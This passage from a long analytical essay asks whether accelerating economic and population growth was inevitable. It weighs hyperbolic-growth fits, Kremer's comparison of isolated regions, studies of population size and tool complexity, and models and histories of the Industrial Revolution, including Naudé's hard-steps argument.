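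Christiano and Garfinkel also disagree about how to count time. Christiano prefers to count doublings, while Garfinkel's statistical test gave more weight to years. If growth speeds up about once every few doublings, then the five centuries since 1500 are roughly as informative as the previous eleven thousand years, because so much growth happened in them. If growth is equally likely to speed up in any century, the long early period is far more informative. Counting doublings seems more natural if more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people, but whether growth works this way is in dispute.

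Roodman objects mainly to the method, because any curve will fit any data if we can call whatever is left over random error. He therefore wants each side to say what the errors should look like. For instance, an S-curve that levels off in 1950 will be too low in every later decade, and a run of errors in the same direction is a sign that the curve has the wrong shape. Kremer checked his errors for such patterns, while Hanson and Garfinkel didn't build a full statistical model that specified what the errors should look like.

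Roodman's own test gives some support to the idea of jumps. He fitted his model to output up to 1700 and used it to predict 1820. The economy of 1820 was larger than predicted, and under the model a surprise that big had about a one in ten chance. That isn't very unlikely, but Roodman took it seriously enough to say that growth may be best seen as speeding up in episodes. However, he knows of no simple theory that would produce them. Adding several exponential curves together, for example, implies that a tiny industrial economy already existed 12,000 years ago and needed time to become noticeable.

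The two sides end the discussion closer than they began. Garfinkel regards noisy hyperbolic growth and a one-off change as about equally plausible, and thinks growth within each era may not have followed any neat curve. He says that even someone who was sure of the jumps should put the chance of at least one more above 50%. Christiano says that, judging from the growth record, his answer to whether a take-off is coming soon is "maybe, maybe not", so he looks at current technology instead.

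### A curve with a jump in it

Growth might have sped up gradually and also jumped. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) found both patterns in population figures from 10,000 BC to 2023.

Until about 3000 BC, growth was nearly exponential. Population took 2,800 years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so it doubled roughly every 1,900 years. It then began to grow faster than exponentially. Yakovenko describes both periods with one equation, in which the growth rate is the sum of a constant and a part that rises with population:

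growth rate = (1 / 2,800) × (1 + population / 390 million)

While the population was far below 390 million, the second part hardly mattered and growth looked steady. By about 1200 the two parts were equal. This helps the case for a general mechanism, because a feedback from population to growth could have existed all along and been too weak to see. Thousands of years of steady growth therefore aren't enough to rule one out.

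That equation stops fitting the data around 1693, when there were about 580 million people. Yakovenko had to change its parameters, and growth went from about 0.09% a year to about 0.39%. With the old parameters, the singularity would have come in 3130, and only about 800 million people would be alive today. With the new ones, it comes in 2030. If this is right, feedback would eventually have produced a take-off, but something else brought it forward by eleven centuries.

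Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, but Garfinkel notes that coal didn't matter much to growth until the nineteenth century. New crops and wider trade fit the timing of the change better.

The early part of the fit also depends on the sort of figures that Garfinkel distrusts. Yakovenko took his pre-1800 population estimates from a single historical database. If somebody guesses the population at two dates thousands of years apart and fills the gap with a constant growth rate, the result is an exponential curve, whatever happened in between. The growth from 10,000 to 3000 BC could be real or could come from filling a gap this way.

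For the modern period, Yakovenko plots one divided by the population, so that hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line falling to zero at the singularity. The points follow such a line from about 1800 to 2000, then bend away before reaching zero, so he dates the end of hyperbolic growth to about 2000. But the growth rate has been falling since 1968, which suggests an earlier end. A plot of total population shows this change late because the people already alive stay in the total.

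Yakovenko rounded off the curve to avoid an infinite population. His version peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. The peak comes in the mid-2080s in the United Nations' 2024 projections, and Hart gives its size as 10.3 billion. The population in October 2026, 8.3 billion, is already above Yakovenko's maximum, although he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's.

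The fall after 2030 is much less believable than the peak. More than 60 million people die each year, and the number is rising as populations age. Without an enormous disaster, losing 2.4 billion people in 32 years would require almost no births. The formula gives such a steep fall because its curve is nearly symmetrical, so population falls about as fast as it rose. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had rounded off the same kind of curve differently, so that population levels off without falling. Yakovenko shows that Kapitza's curve fits recent data badly, but Yakovenko's own curve has growth peaking at about 1.6% in 1998, whereas actual growth peaked at 2.1% thirty years earlier.

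Yakovenko suggests that population growth had to slow because it can't keep speeding up once the time population takes to multiply is comparable to a human lifetime. On his curve, population never grows by a factor of 2.7 in much less than 64 years. Economic output has already passed that limit, since at its 2000 to 2019 growth rate the world economy grows by the same factor in about 27 years.

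## Did human societies cut off from one another accelerate separately?

Comparing populations that had no contact with one another is a better way to test whether humanity would have sped up without one lucky region than looking at world population figures, which can't show this. The end of the last ice age created several such populations. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice caps raised the seas, which flooded the land bridges between continents. People in the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island then had almost no way of learning from one another, but they all belonged to one species and started with broadly similar tools.

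### Kremer's natural experiment

Kremer used these isolated regions to test his claim that more people means faster invention. If every region started with the same technology and the same number of people per square kilometre, the larger ones had more inventors and should have pulled ahead. By 1500, just after Columbus's first voyage, the larger regions did have more advanced technology, as he predicted. The Old World was first, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians came next and were hunter-gatherers, as were Tasmanians, who had fewer kinds of tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

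There are 120 ways to rank five regions, so if size made no difference, this order had a 1 in 120 chance of occurring. Without Flinders Island, the chance is 1 in 24. Both figures overstate the evidence, because Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island were once parts of one landmass with similar plants and animals. Counting them as a single case leaves three regions and a 1 in 6 chance.

New Guinea, which Kremer doesn't rank separately, is a more serious problem. It is about a tenth the size of Australia, and the two formed one landmass until roughly 8,000 years ago. Yet New Guineans were growing crops on mounds in highland swamps by about 4500 BC, while Australians went on foraging. Sailors from Asia brought new crops and animals some 3,000 years after that.

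Kremer also tried to predict how crowded each region would be. Under hyperbolic growth, one divided by the population falls in a straight line, so the land available per person shrinks by the same amount every year. In his model that amount is proportional to the region's area. With his numbers, this gives

km² per person in 1500 = 32.54 − 0.385 × land area in millions of km²

The 32.54 comes from an estimate of world population in 10,000 BC. Kremer chose the strength of the feedback, which determines the 0.385, so that the model would fit the Old World.

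| Region | Land (million km²) | People in 1500 | Actual people per km² | Model's people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

If the Americas had 14 million people, their population density was more than six times what the model predicts. Many historians now think that estimate is too low. With 50 million people, the density would have been 23 times the prediction. Kremer suggests that farming may have made a group of related inventions possible there. He also calculates that the predicted density would rise to about 0.2 if the world had started with 10 million people instead of 4 million and sub-Saharan Africa counted as a separate region.

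Kremer calls some of his assumptions "heroic", and fitting his model to the Old World shows why. The fit requires a feedback more than six times as strong as the one he estimated from world population. It also implies that the Old World's population was growing by 1.4% a year in 1500, when the world's actual rate was about 0.25%, and would become infinite about 73 years later. The ranking of the regions is better evidence for his theory than their population densities are.

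In the model, Australia's population also hardly grows in 11,500 years. However, *Holocene Demographic Changes and the Emergence of Complex Societies in Prehistoric Australia* (Williams, Ulm and colleagues, 2015) reports, based on radiocarbon dates, that people spread rapidly between 9,000 and 6,000 years ago and established growing populations across about 75% of the continent. They did this without farming, so a foraging society was not necessarily stagnant.

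Kremer adds two less isolated cases, Britain and Japan. Britain fits his theory well. The sea separated it from the continent around 5500 BC, and immigrants later brought farming (about 4000 BC) and metalworking (about 2300 BC). Japan fits less well than he thought, because its foragers were making pottery more than 14,000 years ago, thousands of years before anyone in western Asia.

### Was it size or luck?

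Larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond argued that this mattered greatly because farming needs wild species that people can domesticate. Of the 56 wild grasses with the heaviest seeds, 32 grow in the Mediterranean climates of western Eurasia, 11 in the Americas and two in Australia. Of the 14 large mammals that people domesticated in ancient times, 13 came from Eurasia and North Africa, one from South America and none from Australia. Diamond added that crops spread easily between east and west, where the seasons are similar, but slowly between north and south.

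Diamond's explanation is hard to separate from Kremer's with so few regions to compare, since the Old World comes first on both. New Guinea supports Diamond's explanation, because it had little land but plenty of useful plants, including taro, bananas and sugar cane. Mexican farmers, however, bred maize from a wild grass whose ears hold about a dozen hard seeds, so poor starting material may have slowed them down but didn't stop them.

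If acceleration depends only on population size, it will happen on any planet with a large population of inventive beings, but if Diamond is right, the planet must also have species worth domesticating.

Climate explains when farming began better than it explains who had the most advanced technology. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming was impossible during the last ice age because the climate was dry and changed too quickly, and the air held too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well. These conditions improved on every continent at about the same time, so the improvement can't explain why technology advanced further on some continents than on others. Differences in local climate might explain it. More than half of Australia, for example, is desert.

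Old World germs killed most of the people in the Americas after 1492. This explains much of what happened afterwards, but not the technological gap, which already existed when European ships arrived. Settlement dates don't explain the gap either. People reached Australia at least 50,000 years ago and the Americas perhaps 15,000 to 23,000 years ago, so if a head start were decisive, Australia would have been ahead of the Americas.

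### What Tasmania lost

In Tasmania, isolation seems to have made technology go backwards. Kremer, following Diamond, reports that when Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had no boomerangs, spear-throwers, polished stone tools, stone tools with handles or bone tools, and no way to make fire. In Henrich's model, people copy skills imperfectly, so a few thousand people may be too few to maintain difficult ones.

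Tasmanians may not have lost all of these things, though. Mainlanders may have invented or adopted several of them after the sea rose. The claim about fire is also doubtful, because it relies on colonists who saw Tasmanians carrying burning torches but didn't see them light one.

According to *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016), bone points are the only kind of object that Tasmanians certainly stopped making, probably about 4,000 years ago. Bone points are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. If the population had been too small to maintain its most difficult skills, those skills should have disappeared first.

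Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that a simple object can be part of a complicated set. People who forget how to make bowstrings have no use for what they know about arrows. Bone points might similarly have belonged to a set that included sewn clothing. But they leave the detailed evidence on Tasmania for another paper, and add that little in the theory depends on this case. Tasmania is therefore good evidence that a small, isolated population may develop little new technology, but weak evidence that such a population's technology generally declines.

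The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a clearer example of loss. After an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older people, this group of a few hundred stopped making kayaks and bows. They started again in the 1860s, when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read, 2012) uses the same people as evidence against Henrich, because they had complicated tools despite their small numbers. A small group can evidently keep such tools for generations but lose them in a single disaster.

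### Counting tools

In Oceania the sea makes it easier to tell who shared ideas with whom. For *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool and the parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Here are six of the ten societies:

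| Society | Population | Kinds of tool | Average parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | 13 | 3.2 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | 22 | 4.7 |
| Trobriand Islands | 8,000 | 19 | 4.0 |
| Manus | 13,000 | 28 | 6.6 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | 55 | 5.4 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | 71 | 6.6 |

Overall, the larger societies had more kinds of tool, although the Trobriand Islands had fewer than Tikopia despite having five times as many people. The pattern doesn't depend on Hawaii alone, since Tonga had the most people and the most kinds of tool among the other nine societies. Between Malekula and Hawaii, each doubling of population goes with about 24% more kinds of tool. These figures show how much technology the societies had at one time, but not how quickly any of them was improving it.

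*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern in 40 groups of farmers and herders. Mark Collard also worked with Vaesen on the critique, which accepts both results but gives more weight to six studies that found no effect of population once they considered other causes. Four of the six found that tool kits varied only with environmental risk, such as the danger of running out of food. Vaesen and colleagues add that larger societies have more specialists, who have more time to practise. The positive studies might therefore have picked up the effect of specialisation rather than population size.

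Henrich and colleagues object that the six studies are not six separate tests. Several use the same or very similar data on hunter-gatherers, and one, they say, contains no test. The population figures are also poor. For 15 groups in and around California, they compared the main source with an older review and found that the numbers matched for only one group. The North Foothills Yokuts numbered 360 in one source and 3,900 in the other.

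Their main objection is that these studies counted the people in each local group, while the theory is about how many people share ideas, which can be far more. Nine of the groups in one study were Shoshone, who married one another and held yearly rituals together. Some of their neighbours in California used the same shell money across large areas. Comparing the tools of such groups is like comparing the tools in American cities and concluding that population doesn't matter because small cities have the same tools as large ones.

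This is a good reason to distrust the negative results, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because its supporters can explain almost any failure by saying that the researchers drew the boundaries in the wrong place. The number of people who share ideas is also hard to work out. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) shows that it depends on how people learn. If one teacher trains everybody, for instance, a large population can behave like a much smaller one.

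The two sides also disagree about how people in small societies learn. Vaesen and colleagues say children mostly copy their parents, whereas Henrich's model depends on at least some people copying the most skilled. Henrich and colleagues answer that people learn first from their parents and later from experts. For example, Aka foragers in central Africa said they had learned most skills from a parent, but young men also learned hunting from great elephant hunters. In another study in the Congo Basin, adults' food taboos no longer matched those of their parents. This evidence makes Henrich's assumption reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the effect of population is outside the laboratory.

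Overall, population size seems to matter more for farmers than for foragers, a possibility that *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023) mentions. This may be because farmers have more possessions, or because the boundaries between their groups are easier to identify.

### The same inventions in separate places

The Americas are more informative than any of the islands because their people built cities and empires. People in several other regions also took up farming independently. The dates in the table are approximate, and archaeologists often revise them.

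| Region | Farming | Cities | States | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South-west Asia | 9000 BC | 3500 BC | 3500 BC | 3300 BC |
| China | 8000 BC | 3000 BC | 1900 BC, perhaps earlier | 1250 BC |
| Mexico and Central America | 8000 BC | 500 BC | 300 BC | 500 BC |
| Andes | 8000 BC | 2600 BC | AD 1 to 200 | none, but records on knotted cords |
| New Guinea | 4500 BC | none | none | none |
| Eastern North America | 3000 BC | AD 1050 | none | none |

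People and goods could cross Eurasia, so south-west Asia and China are not completely separate cases. But when the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found kings, taxes, markets, schools and priests who studied the stars, even though the last common ancestors of the Aztecs and the Spanish had been foragers. All these similarities are hard to attribute to chance, and they are the best evidence that large human populations tend to develop in the same direction.

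Isolated human societies are weaker evidence about intelligent beings in general, because their members all had the same sort of brain and the same need for food. These societies also took up farming within a few thousand years of the same change in climate, so their attempts at it weren't fully independent. If the warm period had ended early, they might all have failed.

Farming didn't always lead to cities and writing, either. New Guineans farmed for about 6,000 years without developing states. Kremer's argument explains this better than it explains the origin of farming, because New Guinea had too little land to support a population like China's or Mexico's. Its steep mountains also kept people apart, and its main crops, unlike grain, were hard to store and tax.

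Societies can reach the same stages without accelerating. In Mexico, people foraged for perhaps 5,000 years before they domesticated squash, then took another 6,000 to make maize their main food. Cities and writing followed only about 1,500 years later. This looks like acceleration, although a short list of milestones can easily mislead. In 1500 the Americas were still well behind the Old World, with no iron tools or ploughs, and with wheels only on small figures that may have been toys. Nobody knows whether they would have caught up or industrialised, because the European conquest ended their separate development.

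### Do the parts of a complex society come together?

In 2018 Peter Turchin, Thomas Currie and colleagues made a broader comparison using the Seshat databank, in which historians and archaeologists record features of past societies. They studied 414 societies from 30 regions over the last 10,000 years, combining 51 variables into nine measures, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, government, writing and money. The single weighted combination of these measures that best captured the variation between societies accounted for about three-quarters of it.

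If you know how large a society was, you can make a good guess about its government, records and roads. Turchin and colleagues found this on several continents, which suggests that societies have only a few workable ways of organising large numbers of people.

The choice of measures almost guaranteed part of this result. Four of the nine are the society's population, its territory, the population of its capital and the number of levels in its hierarchy, which would be closely related in nearly any society. The 414 societies are also far from independent of one another. Many were successive societies in the same place, and most of the regions were in Africa, Europe or Asia, where people copied their neighbours.

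Missing evidence is another problem. A later study that used Seshat to date the rise of moralising gods was retracted in 2021, after Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that it had treated missing information about such gods as evidence that people didn't believe in them. The mistake didn't involve the nine measures, but they also had missing values, which the team had to estimate.

A single dimension can also hide differences in the order of events. Jaeweon Shin and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2020 and found that societies tended to grow in size first, then improve how they handled information, and then grow again. The Inca Empire had perhaps ten million people but no writing and little or no money, so even large societies could do without things that seem essential elsewhere.

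The result also does not show that societies tend to become more complex. When the western Roman Empire collapsed, its cities, trade and government shrank together. Such a decline would fit a single dimension as well as growth does.

### A million years of hand-axes

Early humans began making hand-axes, teardrop-shaped stones worked on both faces, about 1.76 million years ago, and their descendants were still making them more than a million years later. Archaeologists call this tradition the Acheulean.

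In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps in 62 stone toolmaking sequences from 57 sites to find out when toolmakers began to build on what earlier generations knew. For comparison, they used tools made by other primates, tools made by modern people with no experience of stoneworking, and tools produced by striking stones at random.

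| Tools | Steps |
|---|---|
| Comparison group | 1 to 6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

The highest number of steps rose by three over 1.2 million years and then by 11 over the last 600,000 years, about seven times as fast. Paige and Perreault conclude that people were relying on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago.

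The date is quite uncertain. In *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, an earlier analysis of 1,197 tool collections, Paige (2022) dated reliance on cumulative culture to about two million years ago. He also warned that recent sites are over-represented, which makes it hard to date any speed-up. More sites mean a better chance of finding an unusually complicated tool, so the highest number of steps could rise for that reason alone. In Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, the anthropologist Alex Mesoudi points out that earlier people may have made ropes, nets and wooden structures that have since rotted away.

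The hand-axe makers did improve their methods towards the end. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* (2025), a study of finds from Jaljulia in Israel, describes a complicated variety of stoneworking and interprets some of the hand-axes as evidence of cumulative culture. But these improvements came only after a very long time.

One possible explanation for the wait, from Kremer's theory, is that there were very few people. He estimates that the world's population a million years ago was 125,000. With the feedback he estimated from later history, a population that small would take about a million years to double. In his population figures, it doubled about four times faster, perhaps because people were also spreading into new land and still evolving.

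The other explanation is that these early humans couldn't build on one another's inventions, however large their population was. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap between the earliest African toolmaking sites long enough to suggest that people had lost the skill. This could mean that each generation taught the next without adding much. But untrained people today can make tools of similar complexity, so early humans might instead have kept reinventing them.

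Those untrained people had modern brains, but their stone tools were no more complicated than the ones that much smaller-brained toolmakers made two million years ago. Intelligence helps a person solve a problem, but technology improves over generations only if other people learn the solution and add to it, perhaps with the help of language.

Cumulative culture doesn't guarantee fast progress. Neanderthals had it, and their tools took nine to 13 steps to make, according to Scientific American. They lived in small, scattered groups and died out about 40,000 years ago without ever farming.

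## Was an industrial revolution bound to happen somewhere?

People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, but industrial growth began only once, in Britain, and spread from there. In *The Industrial Revolution*, Lucas (2004) uses "industrial revolution" to mean the start of lasting growth in income per person, which no society had achieved before about 1750 or 1800. Because industrial growth began only once among so many societies, it seems to have been much less likely than farming.

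But industry also spread much faster than farming. Farming took about 5,000 years to get from south-west Asia to Britain, so people elsewhere had plenty of time to invent it for themselves. The first railway between two large cities opened in England in 1830, and India had railways by 1853 and Japan by 1872. Any society that might have industrialised alone a few centuries later met British machines, and often British soldiers, before it had the chance.

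Suppose ten regions were all certain to industrialise on their own, each at a random date within the same 2,000 years. The first would lead the second by about 180 years on average, with a 60% chance of a lead longer than a century. If industry spreads everywhere within a century, we would therefore usually see only one independent start, even though all ten regions would eventually have industrialised. We would also see only one if Britain had been extraordinarily lucky. The number of starts is therefore almost no help in deciding whether industrialisation was bound to happen or was a fluke, so the argument depends on models of growth and on societies that came close to industrialising.

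### Models in which growth takes off by itself

*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) adds schooling to the feedback loop between population and technology. Schooling isn't worth its cost when technology hardly changes, because children can learn what they need by watching their parents. When change is fast, people who can work out how to use new methods earn more. Educated people also invent more.

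At first the population in this model is small, technology improves slowly and nobody pays for schooling. Better technology increases the population rather than incomes. But the growing population gradually speeds up invention, until parents find it worthwhile to have fewer children and educate them. Education then speeds up invention, which makes education more valuable still. In this model, stagnation can last for thousands of years, through plagues and good harvests, but it ends once the population is large enough.

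Before that point there is a period when the economy could either stagnate or grow. It stays poor if nothing disturbs it, but a big enough shock could start growth early. Galor and Weil don't explore this possibility, but it would mean that luck could greatly change the date of the take-off without changing whether it happens.

Their own figures give some reason to doubt that schooling was the trigger. People born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 averaged 2.3 years of schooling, and those born in the 1850s averaged 5.2. The workers in the first factories had very little, so schooling probably did more to sustain growth than to start it.

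*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) gives a simpler argument. In its model, people can produce goods on farms, which need land, or in factories, which don't. At first, factories are too unproductive to be worth running. Both methods improve at constant rates, so factories must eventually become profitable, and income then rises because land no longer limits it. Hansen and Prescott call this transition inevitable.

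In Hansen and Prescott's model, an industrial revolution is inevitable mainly because they assume that factory methods improve even before anyone uses them. In their simulation, farm productivity grows by about 0.09% a year and factory productivity by about 1.2%, so factory methods become 150,000 times more productive between the years 800 and 1800 while still unused. The model doesn't include inventors who could have made these improvements. It also leaves out institutions that might block new technology, although Hansen and Prescott suggest that institutions and policies may be why England industrialised before China.

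### Models in which growth might never start

In Lucas's earlier model, from 1998, the economy stays stagnant unless something outside the model raises the return on education. His 2004 essay suggests that new technology did this in eighteenth-century England by raising the wages of skilled workers, which led families to have fewer children and invest more in each. The growing number of skilled workers then made skills even more valuable.

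This process can stall. As a society makes more goods that require skill, each extra one is worth less, and some people still have to grow food. Lucas imagines that many early industrial revolutions ended this way, though he doesn't list any, and thinks England escaped partly because it could import its food.

*What Was the Industrial Revolution?* (Lucas, 2018) describes a later model in which people improve their skills by meeting others who know more. Zero growth is always a solution to the model's equation for steady growth. There is also a positive solution if people meet often enough and live long enough to learn from one another. A small improvement in schooling or life expectancy could therefore make growth possible, but stagnation would remain possible.

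Lucas and Sáenz (2025), in *The Global Industrial Revolution*, keep Hansen and Prescott's two methods of production but drop the assumption that unused modern technology improves by itself. Only farming improves without anyone's effort, and the modern sector grows through education. Parents can afford to educate their children only if farm productivity rises fast enough to outweigh the shrinking amount of land per family. If it doesn't, population growth absorbs the gains and the economy stagnates again at a slightly higher income. Once parents start investing in education, modern growth is certain to follow. Lucas and Sáenz call the escape from stagnation "not inevitable". Much of the certainty in Hansen and Prescott's result therefore came from assuming that modern technology improves even when nobody uses it.

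### Where the new ideas came from

Charles Jones tried to measure what had changed. His model uses the equation for invention given earlier, but only people whom society pays to invent count as inventors:

new ideas per year = constant × (share paid to inventors × workforce)^0.75 × existing knowledge^0.5

The power of 0.75 accounts for inventors duplicating one another's work. In the model, people produced about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as between 25,000 and 10,000 BC.

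| | Approximate increase | Effect on new ideas per year |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 500-fold | × 108 |
| Existing knowledge | 17-fold | × 4 |
| Share of output paid to inventors | 1,500-fold | × 245 |

Jones describes the last row as an improvement in property rights, which would include patents and any other laws or customs that let inventors profit from their work. He inferred the size of this improvement rather than measuring it. He assumed that inventors received 5% of output in the twentieth century, then calculated what share they must have received in each earlier period for the model to match the population data. The factor of 245 therefore includes anything else that made people more inventive, such as writing, printing or the scientific method.

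Some of the calculated shares are strange. They are zero from 500 BC to AD 600 and again in the seventeenth century, so the model includes no new ideas in the century when the telescope and the pendulum clock were invented. The shares are zero because world population grew slowly in those periods. Jones attributed slow growth to wars, plagues and other shocks to production, and his method sets the inventors' share to zero whenever it includes such a shock.

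The share of output paid to inventors also had a larger overall effect than the workforce because of the twentieth century. The two effects were almost equal between 1500 and 1900, when the share made ideas come about 39 times as fast as in the earliest period and the workforce made them come about 38 times as fast.

Jones then simulated a world in which inventors' share stayed at its nineteenth-century level of 0.4%. Income per person still took off, but more than 300 years later. He concluded that in his model an industrial revolution was inevitable eventually, but not necessarily when it actually happened.

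The 300-year figure is rough. Even with the better share, the model puts the peak of world population growth in 2025, when it was in 1968, and projects nearly 26 billion people in 2100.

### Inevitable, but when?

Jones's result depends on the assumption that improvements in technology can more than make up for the shortage of land. The same condition makes population growth accelerate in Kremer's model. With Jones's other parameter values, it holds if the returns to existing knowledge (*φ*) are above −1.25. Below that, technology and population would still grow forever, but people would stay close to subsistence and there would be no industrial revolution.

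The modern estimates of *φ* given earlier fall on both sides of this line, at −2.4 before correcting for researchers' ability and about −0.8 after. If land's share of output is a tenth instead of a third, the line moves to −6.5 and both estimates are above it. Jones therefore shows that slow forces could have produced an industrial revolution, but not that they had to.

"Inevitable" also means little without a time limit. An event with a 5% chance of happening each century has a 92% chance of happening within 5,000 years. If the chance is 0.1% a century, that falls to 5%, though the event is still certain to happen eventually. A delay of 300 years hardly matters to the history of a planet, but a delay of 100,000 years might, because the climate could become unsuitable for farming before an industrial revolution happened.

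### Coal, colonies and wages

Many historians think the Industrial Revolution needed a particular combination of circumstances. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz argued that the Yangzi Delta, the richest part of China, was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century. Both were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre, but England had coal close to its cities and could get cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas. Pomeranz calculated that replacing the American cotton Britain imported in 1830 with wool would have taken 23 million acres of sheep pasture, more than all the country's farmland.

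China had plenty of coal too, but most of it was in the north, far from the Yangtze delta. English mines also tended to flood, which gave their owners a reason to buy steam pumps. Even inefficient pumps were worth using because fuel at a coal mine cost almost nothing. Chinese miners had more trouble with explosions, which pumps could not prevent.

Later research by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues suggests that the delta fell behind around 1700, earlier than Pomeranz thought. The colonies may not have been essential, since Britain could have bought more cotton from India or Egypt, though at a higher price. But Galor and Weil suggest that American land may have been crucial to Europe, even though their model does not depend on such luck. Food imports and emigration in the nineteenth century eased the pressure on land after incomes had begun to rise but before families became smaller.

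The economic historian Robert Allen argued in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that Britain invented labour-saving machines because its labour was expensive and its energy cheap. He calculated that a spinning jenny, which let one worker spin many threads at once, earned its buyer about 38% a year in England and 2.5% in France, but lost money in India. Even clever French inventors would have had little reason to develop one.

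Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider have since found that English hand-spinners, who were mostly women and children, earned very little, which weakens Allen's explanation of the jenny. His account of steam is stronger. Early steam engines burned about 45 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. British engineers eventually reduced this to about two pounds, which made the engines worth using where coal was expensive. This explains why industry spread so easily from a country with such unusual prices.

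### A culture of knowledge

Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, puts more weight on beliefs. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he argues that educated Europeans came to think that studying nature could make life better, and that they shared their results by letter and in print. Europe was divided into many states, so a thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to another state and still have readers across Europe. In China, a single government chose officials through examinations that rewarded knowledge of the classics.

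The early spinning machines needed hardly any science, so Mokyr's argument explains why growth continued after 1820 better than why it started. The argument is also hard to test, because nobody can measure belief in progress very well and because growing trade and cheap books may have produced that belief.

These historians mostly explain why industrialisation began in Britain or Europe, and why in the eighteenth century. Someone could accept their explanations and still expect another region to have industrialised by 2300. The argument against inevitability is stronger if several of the circumstances they cite were necessary and seldom occurred together. Coal is the most likely to have been necessary, but many early cotton mills ran on water power, so coal may have been needed only for growth to continue.

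### Growth that stopped

China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) came closest to an earlier industrial revolution. Its people made iron with coal, printed with movable type, sailed by compass and used paper money. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that they made about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, close to what all of Europe made in 1700, although other historians distrust the figure. In 1127 Jurchen invaders took the north, including the capital and major ironworks, and the Mongols had conquered the rest by 1279. Nobody knows whether Song growth would have lasted without these invasions.

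Other societies had shorter or smaller spurts of economic growth. Jones cites evidence that wages in Athens in 328 BC were about the same as in fifteenth-century Britain. In the seventeenth century, the Dutch used windmills and peat to become the richest people in Europe, but their economy then grew very little for more than a century. The sociologist Jack Goldstone calls such spurts "efflorescences" and considers them fairly common.

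Jones suggests that they ended when societies lost the institutions that rewarded invention. He adds that good institutions achieve less in a small population. The world had about 320 million people in 1100 and 900 million in 1800. In his model, the same rewards would therefore have produced less than half as many ideas in Song times as in 1800, even before counting the extra knowledge available later.

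If there were four failed spurts and one success, the chance of success per spurt might be about one in five. At that rate, ten spurts would give an 89% chance of at least one industrial revolution. But the number of failures depends on who makes the list, and the chance of success probably rose over time. The British had gunpowder, paper and the compass, all of which came from China, so the Song spurt may have helped the British one succeed.

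### Six hard steps?

Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, argues that industrialisation was very unlikely. His argument uses a model that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 to explain why intelligent life appeared so late in Earth's history. Carter supposed that evolution had to pass through several hard steps, each so improbable that it would normally take much longer than the time available. If there are *k* steps, then

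chance of having completed them all by time *t* is proportional to *t*^*k*

Doubling the time doubles the chance of success if one step is needed, but multiplies it by 64 if six are needed. With six steps, success therefore tends to come late if it comes at all.

Naudé draws six steps from the literature on economic growth: a large population, skilled people, smaller families, good institutions, a culture that applies science to technology, and cheap energy. To date the last step, he looks for the point where figures for world output since AD 1 begin to follow a power law, a pattern in which a few very large values dominate. This gives 1700, close to the break that Yakovenko found in population figures. The calculation doesn't use the number of steps, so it can't support the choice of six.

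He tests that number against the growth of world output between AD 1 and 1700, and gets a *k* of 0.6. He keeps the six steps and replaces the output figures with a new series that has an exponent of 6 built into it, so the new series can't count as evidence for six steps.

The test wouldn't have shown much even if it had worked. Carter's formula gives the chance of finishing all the steps, but Naudé applies it to the size of an economy. The exponent also depends on when the clock starts, and AD 1 has no special significance for industrialisation. If we use only his output figures for AD 1 and 1700, *k* is about 0.2 if the clock starts in AD 1, 8 if it starts in 10,000 BC, and over 200 if it starts 300,000 years ago with the first modern humans.

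Naudé compares industrialisation to cancer, which can also require several rare events (mutations in one cell). If the risk of a cancer rises with the sixth power of age, people of 60 have 729 times the risk of people of 20. Researchers can check this against the records of many patients of different ages, but they can't do the same for industrial revolutions because they have only one case.

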